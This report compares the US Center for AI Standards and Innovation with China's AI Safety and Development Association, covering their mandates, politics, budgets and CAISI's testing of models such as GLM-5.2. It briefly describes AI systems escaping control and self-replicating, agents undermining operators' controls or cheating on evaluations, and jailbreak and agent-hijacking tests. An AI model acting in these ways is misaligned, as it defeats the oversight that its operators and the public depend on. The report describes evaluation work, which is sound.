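# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the China AI Safety and Development Association as counterparts

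## What are these two bodies, and why might they be linked?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, and often tests, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for serious risks. The United States set one up in 2023 and has renamed it twice since; for most of 2025 and 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is a coalition of research institutions whose backers present it as the Chinese equivalent.

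CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Below, "CAISI" refers to the center at every date after June 2025. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, a recruitment page, the center is a research unit that reports directly to the agency's director, and leading companies voluntarily let it evaluate their most capable models before release. It is small, receiving $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

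CnAISDA launched publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It brings together eight existing institutions, with Tsinghua University in Beijing as the main contact point, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported the week before the launch. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety and has "network" in place of "association". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the fullest study of CnAISDA's origins, suspect that the word order is deliberate, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first for domestic ones. The Mandarin word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern quite different dangers from an English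 text on AI safety.

### How the institutes began and spread

The model comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain turned its existing taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, calls the world's first government body of its type. The United States announced its own institute at the summit. The organisers had argued over whether to invite China and did not know whether it would accept. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which the signatories acknowledged that the most capable models might do serious, even catastrophic, harm. China did not set up an institute of its own at the time.

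Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had launched an institute by the Paris summit in February 2025. By then, several of them had formed an international network that did not include China. The early institutes were much alike. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the British process that led up to Bletchley heavily influenced them all, and they focused mainly on safety evaluations of advanced AI systems. Most of their other work was research and help with technical standards.

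The later bodies differed from the earlier ones in form and in their concerns. Britain and the United States had created new government organizations, and the British one started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Canada, France and India instead gave the task to groups of existing institutions. A new organization can hire its own testers and sign its own agreements with AI companies. Spreading the work across existing institutions costs less and starts with people who already know the subject, but the staff and laboratories still belong to the members, so the joint body can do only what they agree to do for it.

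CnAISDA takes the second form. China had a particular reason to prefer a coalition, because several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing during 2024 to become the national institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. CnAISDA's concerns, though, are closer to those of the first British and American institutes than to those of other coalition institutes. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris a month later called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

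### What an evaluation is

The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

One small example is DualChem, a benchmark (a standardized test) of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tools for testing AI, released it in autumn 2026 under a research agreement with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose. For example, a procedure for synthesizing a substance may help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale wanted to learn how much "uplift" (help beyond what the person already knows) a novice could get, and whether models hold back when they should. It tested about 30 frontier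 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often identified a question's potential harmful use and answered anyway, and how readily they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

These are the company's own figures, and a correct answer is only an indirect measure of uplift. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing how novices do on a task with and without the model. Still, the example shows why evaluators keep their questions private. Scale withholds the data because a model trained on the questions will score well even if it lacks the skill.

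Access to a model matters as much as the questions. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, requires the developer's cooperation because nobody else has the model yet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and test it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and CAISI later assessed it. A foreign government needs no permission to test an open-weight model, but it would need a great deal of permission to test one that the company had not released.

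A quiz cannot measure two of the dangers that evaluators look for. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Autonomous replication, in which the system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there without human help, would make this worse because switching off the original would no longer end the problem. Tests for these dangers have no answer key, so the evaluator has to give the system a long task in a closed environment and watch what it does. Official guidance already covers milder forms of this behaviour. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

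### The changing name of the US body

The Trump administration first renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan in May that would have kept the word "safety", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the center's primary role was "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, agree terms with companies and help industry write voluntary standards.

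The center's second renaming was part of a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI on agency websites and in reports and other non-statutory documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Under the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. The choice of words is unfortunate because, in the research literature, superintelligence means a system that outdoes humans at every conceivable task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* makes this objection and adds that current models are nowhere near that level. CAISI's new title therefore does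 not indicate which systems it tests.

NIST seems to have changed the name within a day. Its recruitment page for the center uses "CAISSI" throughout and is stamped as updated on 30 September 2026. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's general page on AI under its new heading, was last modified at 15:49 that afternoon. If the stamps record the last edits, the new name was in public use by 30 September, more than two weeks before the incident guidance of 16 October. That is the date of the first known use, but perhaps not of any legal renaming. NIST's web page for the center still uses the old name for older work, listing the report on GLM-5.2 as a CAISI assessment.

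### The case for a link, and a first doubt

The most obvious reason for the two bodies to deal with each other is that the United States and China both build frontier models. Singer and colleagues take the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as confirmation that Chinese developers had become globally competitive. An arrangement that covered only one country's models would miss a large share of the systems that could do harm.

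Some of that harm would cross borders, though not every AI risk does. China blocks many foreign services, and Singer and colleagues think its leaders may worry more about failures of domestic models than about foreign products that ordinary citizens cannot reach. But blocking websites would not stop a pathogen made with a model's help, and it would be a poor defence against a system that had escaped its operators and was copying itself between machines. Because of these dangers, each government has a stake in how well the other country's developers test their models.

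Linking the two bodies might also make their results easier to believe. NIST (2026), in a slide presentation that March, listed "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among the things CAISI tracks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current tasks include checking the AI systems of "adversaries" for back doors and malign foreign influence. A Chinese developer who reads a CAISI report on its model therefore has some grounds to suspect the motive, however careful the work, and an American company would read a Chinese report the same way. If testers in both countries ran the same test on the same model and found much the same problems, one of them would be confirming bad news about its own side, and neither government could easily attribute the finding to rivalry. This is a guess, though a reasonable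 one, about how officials and companies would react.

Two bodies that share a bad test can agree and both be wrong. Sharing tests is also risky, because a test for dangerous chemistry contains some dangerous chemistry, and American policymakers already worry that technical cooperation might inadvertently improve capabilities with military uses. The two governments opened an AI dialogue in September 2026, but talks do not supply people who can run tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust, since neither country has yet built a fully mature system for governing frontier AI.

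All of this assumes that CAISI and CnAISDA are the right two bodies to link, but the evidence for that is weaker than their labels suggest. The official programme of the Paris summit listed CnAISDA as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs who became its public champion, made the same claim. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* rejects the comparison outright, arguing that CnAISDA is a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Singer and colleagues are more sympathetic but similarly found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own and did not itself test models. Its main job was to represent China abroad.

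The American body dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025 but continued testing, so a name can also understate what an institution does. The comparison should therefore rest on which institutions do the work. In October 2024, before CnAISDA existed, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified five Chinese institutions that each already did part of what the British and American institutes do. Four of them later appeared in CnAISDA, directly or through their parent university. The fifth, a national standards committee known as TC260, is not on the membership list that DigiChina published, so at least one core function is performed outside the coalition.

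Since those early descriptions, Chinese companies have renewed a set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name. They did so at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Collecting pledges is different from testing models, however. On the evidence of 2025, an American evaluator who wanted to compare chemistry scores with a Chinese colleague would find one at a member institution such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CnAISDA could at most introduce them.

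## What is the US center's job, and who controls it?

CAISI has its own testers, and a government department decides what they should look for. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name in June 2025, it gave the center six tasks:

- to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
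- to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- to look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including back doors;
- to work out test methods, and run tests, with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
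- to represent US interests abroad, which means resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards.

NIST kept all six tasks after the second renaming. In late November 2026, the center's web page listed the same tasks as the 2025 text, except that it used "SI" instead of "AI" and no longer mentioned one of NIST's internal laboratories.

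Several of these tasks are hard to reconcile with having a Chinese partner. Neither text defines "adversary", but NIST's slides of March 2026 leave little doubt that it means China. They list "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models as a separate line of work, and they cite the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for testing those models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The task of representing US interests would also complicate any common test. A center told to secure American dominance of standards could still agree on a method with foreigners, but it would have to explain at home why a shared method was better than an American one.

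Neither version of the list mentions loss of control. The evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" allows other risks, but "demonstrable" may exclude the worst forms of loss of control, which have not happened and which nobody can demonstrate. The nearest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' systems. In practice the center has gone somewhat further. It has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST's October 2026 incident guidance covered agents that undermine their operators' controls. The mandate probably allows evaluators to study loss of control but does not require it.

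### Legal powers

CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release. No statute sets out its tasks, so a Commerce Secretary can rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 commentary in Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

The same commentary gives the example of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, blocked earlier in 2026 using export controls. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders fought over. Commerce therefore has coercive powers over AI companies that CAISI doesn't share.

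Two proposals in Congress would make the center more secure, but neither had become law when Transformer described them in July. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June, would write the center's current work into law and require a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that under this bill the center would do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

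The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the center out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. The center would license the private organizations that audit AI models, but not the models themselves. Companies would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. Most Democrats found the draft's limits on state AI laws too broad, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

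### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigned a new kind of government testing to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would help find software flaws and distribute patches.

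The order gave a larger job to the Treasury and two security agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's signals-intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had 60 days, until the start of August, to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so it gives the security agencies no more power to compel a test than CAISI has.

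The order does not mention CAISI. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found that the White House added Commerce between the May draft and the signed version. The draft had also allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security from the same month, went to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary.

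This reversed the agencies' earlier roles. In March, NIST had described CAISI as the government's central hub for testing models and as chair of a taskforce on national-security risks, whose members included the NSA and CISA. Three months later, those members had the lead, while CAISI's parent agency only had to be consulted. Some administration officials complained that the order directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The report called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

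The new process under the order is classified and covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not affect CAISI's work on biology and chemistry or its unclassified testing.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 critique from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would give NIST a larger role than the order does, but the testing would still happen outside NIST.

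### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body with a claim on CAISI's work, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its three vice-chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the government's personnel office, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027.

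CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force overlap most clearly in dealing with companies. Commerce made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. Trump's announcement, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, has the Force coordinate the government's engagement with "Super Intelligence Companies". The Force's report will also cover standards for advanced models, and its charter, as reported, includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government. Stan (2026) wrote on 16 October in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force was already telling laboratories to report incidents.

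At its first meeting that week, the Force asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to study three areas of risk, the conservative outlet RedState reported in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Two of them, cybersecurity and biosecurity, are already on CAISI's list. The third, "model control and accountability", is closer to loss of control than anything in CAISI's mandate.

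It is harder to say whether the Force will take over any testing. Its reported duties are to coordinate and recommend, neither of which requires a laboratory. But the intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The official who oversees those agencies now leads the Force, which will advise on the federal government's role. The charter also allows for the Force's work to continue past the deadline or move elsewhere, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes.

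Private auditors could also take some of the center's work. In a White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies promised to use independent auditors. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what role that leaves for government testing.

### Directors and staff

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, and the White House removed him four days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, first wrote that Burns would leave the center altogether but then withdrew the statement, so he may have stayed on in another post. Chris Fall was leading the center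 by July. The Associated Press reported in November that Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. The center formally reports to NIST's director, so the same person now runs the center and oversees it.

Official headcounts for CAISI are scarce. NIST's June 2026 budget slides list its funding but not its staff numbers. The best available measure comes from Transformer, which in July put the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. The Associated Press mentions departures but doesn't say how many.

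The staff have also had little job security. In March 2025 most of them were probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss, and they were bracing for cuts by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. The cuts had not yet reached them. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise. That expertise is the center's main asset. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

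### The budget

Published figures for the center's current budget range from $10 million to $15 million, mostly because they count different things. The $10 million is what Congress set aside for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to a letter to the House appropriations committee from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). NIST's own figures come from *NIST Budget Update*, a 16 June presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

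| Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | ARI, Associated Press |
| $11.0 million | The base from which NIST calculates its 2027 request | Gates and Szakal |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund | Transformer |
| $20 million | The most that the AI Security and Innovation Act could authorize under House rules | Transformer |
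| $28.0 million | The request for fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| $100 million | The draft Great American AI Act | Transformer |

The loan accounts for the gap between $10 million and $15 million. The slides do not explain the extra $1 million in NIST's base figure, which may be money from elsewhere in the agency's budget. For most purposes, the center has $10 million a year it can count on and about $15 million to spend in 2026.

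The comparisons with Britain also agree, although they use different figures for CAISI's funding. The Associated Press says CAISI has one-eighth of Britain's funding, based on $10 million for CAISI, while Transformer says Britain has almost six times as much, based on $15 million. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. With the full $28 million, CAISI would have about a third of that.

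The administration asked for this increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so it evidently does not want to underfund the center. The money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese frontier models and general assessments of AI progress. Obernolte thinks the center needs far more, close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

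### The halt to publication

CAISI was still publishing on 1 May 2026, when it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a few days later the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The notice about the three new partners disappeared from the web the same month. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed the executive order.

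On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies put the order into effect, though testing continued internally. The sources were anonymous. The White House's reply praised Cairncross and the administration's teamwork but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

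In response to the reports, Senator Ted Budd wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. He asked them to let CAISI continue its mission alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Citing competition with China, he argued that CAISI's public reports had exposed serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and so helped American businesses avoid them.

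CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, does not fit a complete halt. The model came out a week after the Journal's report, so CAISI must have done the work while the halt was supposedly in force. Perhaps officials made an exception, or NIST posted the assessment well after its date. An exception would make sense, because a critical report on a Chinese open-weight model reveals no American company's secrets and serves the purpose Budd described.

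In August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on the safety of AI systems, according to the Associated Press. In November the AP wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad if the July assessment came out on time. The evidence better supports a halt to most model assessments, possibly with an exception for at least one Chinese model. By November there was no public sign that the White House had lifted the halt.

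### The reporting line to the White House

In the Associated Press's November report, two former government officials said anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The center apparently still reports formally to NIST's director.

Critics worry that politics will influence decisions on matters such as bioweapons and cybersecurity, and that officials could change or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the choice of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official to lead the Super Intelligence Force treats model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think working closer to Trump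 could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of 2026 give the critics good reason to worry, but they also suggest that the center already had little independence. The White House removed the center's director, took down its announcement and stopped its reports before anyone described an informal reporting line. A direct line could help the center's standing, since the dispute over Mythos and Fable showed that test results count for little when the people who decide have no regular contact with the testers.

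Which office is at the other end matters a great deal, but the Associated Press does not identify it. Cairncross's office ordered the halt to publication, while Kratsios, according to FedScoop, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

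## What can the US center test?

CAISI can test any model whose developer publishes the weights, and any other model that a developer agrees to share. Its reports on Chinese companies all cover models whose weights were published or about to be published. CAISI depends on agreements with the companies to test the leading American models, which are mostly closed.

### Access to American models

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, in the form of memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with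 its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

By September 2025, CAISI and the British institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had looked for security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST reported that both companies had made concrete improvements as a result. UK AISI credited the companies' in-depth access, which went beyond the models to include non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a safeguard works can target its weak points instead of guessing where they are.

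On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarizes the terms, which cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research. Testers from other agencies may take part, and some of the work may happen in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers "frequently" gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which helps because testers learn little about whether a model could answer a dangerous question if it refuses to.

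Microsoft's agreement also includes work on the tests themselves. The company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared datasets and procedures for "adversarial assessments", in which testers probe a system for unexpected behavior, routes to misuse and ways it can fail.

The texts of the agreements do not seem to be public, so it is hard to say exactly what a company may withhold. CAISI noted in December 2025 that participation is voluntary, so a company can presumably decline to submit a model, submit it late or leave its safeguards on. The word "frequently" suggests that companies sometimes leave them on. Companies also seem to keep their models' weights. When CAISI compared American and Chinese models in July 2026, it queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services but downloaded the Chinese ones and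 ran them itself.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

That comparison comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the center's full method. According to CAISI (2026), the center finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order to stop publishing.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on rented Nvidia AI chips (H200, B200 and B300). It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and its suggested prompt for mathematics questions, without which the scores fell by 5–10%. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. These steps make it harder for a developer to blame a poor score on the test setup.

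The American reference models in the main capability table were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro served as a Chinese comparison. For the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are filters outside the model that block certain requests or answers. CAISI did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse.

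The nine capability benchmarks covered four fields:

- **Cyber:** ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. CTF-Archive draws on 285 difficult hacking puzzles.
- **Software:** PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another language. SWE-Bench Verified uses 489 real problems from public software projects.
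- **Science:** FrontierScience has olympiad-style questions, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice ones.
- **Mathematics:** CAISI made three sets of problems from high-school competitions.

The table gives percentages with the margins CAISI reported. These margins are apparently standard errors, as in CAISI's charts, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench | SWE-Bench Verified | FrontierScience | GPQA Diamond |
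|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 32 (estimated) | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
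| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

Every model scored between 95% and 100% in mathematics, so those tests no longer distinguish the models from one another, and GPQA Diamond barely does. GLM-5.2 is clearly behind the American models in hacking and the harder software tasks.

### Combining the scores

CAISI turns results like these into one number per model with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The idea is that a student who answers hard questions correctly deserves more credit than one who answers the same number of easy questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

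p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. For GLM-5.2, that record covered 15 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI scales the results so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving any given task.

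In May 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored it at 800, compared with 1260 for GPT-5.5, each ± 28 points at 95% confidence (CAISI, 2026). The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of the hacking puzzles and estimated its 32% score from those. But the method assumes that ability is a single quantity, so that a model ahead on one kind of task is ahead on every kind. GLM-5.2 fits this assumption poorly, since it is level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but far behind it on PortBench. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

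On the overall scale, GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the cyber scale, it scored close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. "Probably" is a sensible qualification because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same outside the cyber tests. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks Z.ai could not have trained on.

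### GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, and it refused most of them. It was also fairly resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective for each model, but with GLM-5.2 even the best tended to make the answers less detailed.

When CAISI left out the malicious framing, however, the model never refused to help build an attack on ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages. So its safeguards seem to respond more to a request's stated purpose than to the work requested.

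In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. The comparison favors the American models because CAISI turned their external filters back on for this test and ran the Chinese models without any. CAISI chose this setup to match what users would encounter, assuming they run the Chinese models themselves. The setup is reasonable for judging the risk of misuse, but it cannot show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

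GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. CAISI also used a program that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

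All the safeguard results are best cases, because CAISI did not test altered versions of the model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing.

### Changes since the first DeepSeek report

A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. According to the official, the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI published nothing about a Chinese model until 30 September 2025, when it released the first of five public reports.

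| Published | Model | How CAISI compared capability | What else it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Test by test | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Test by test, on eight benchmarks | Censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | One score from many tests, and a lag in months | Cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | One overall score and one for cyber | Hijacking, safeguards |
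| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Cyber only | Safeguards, briefly |

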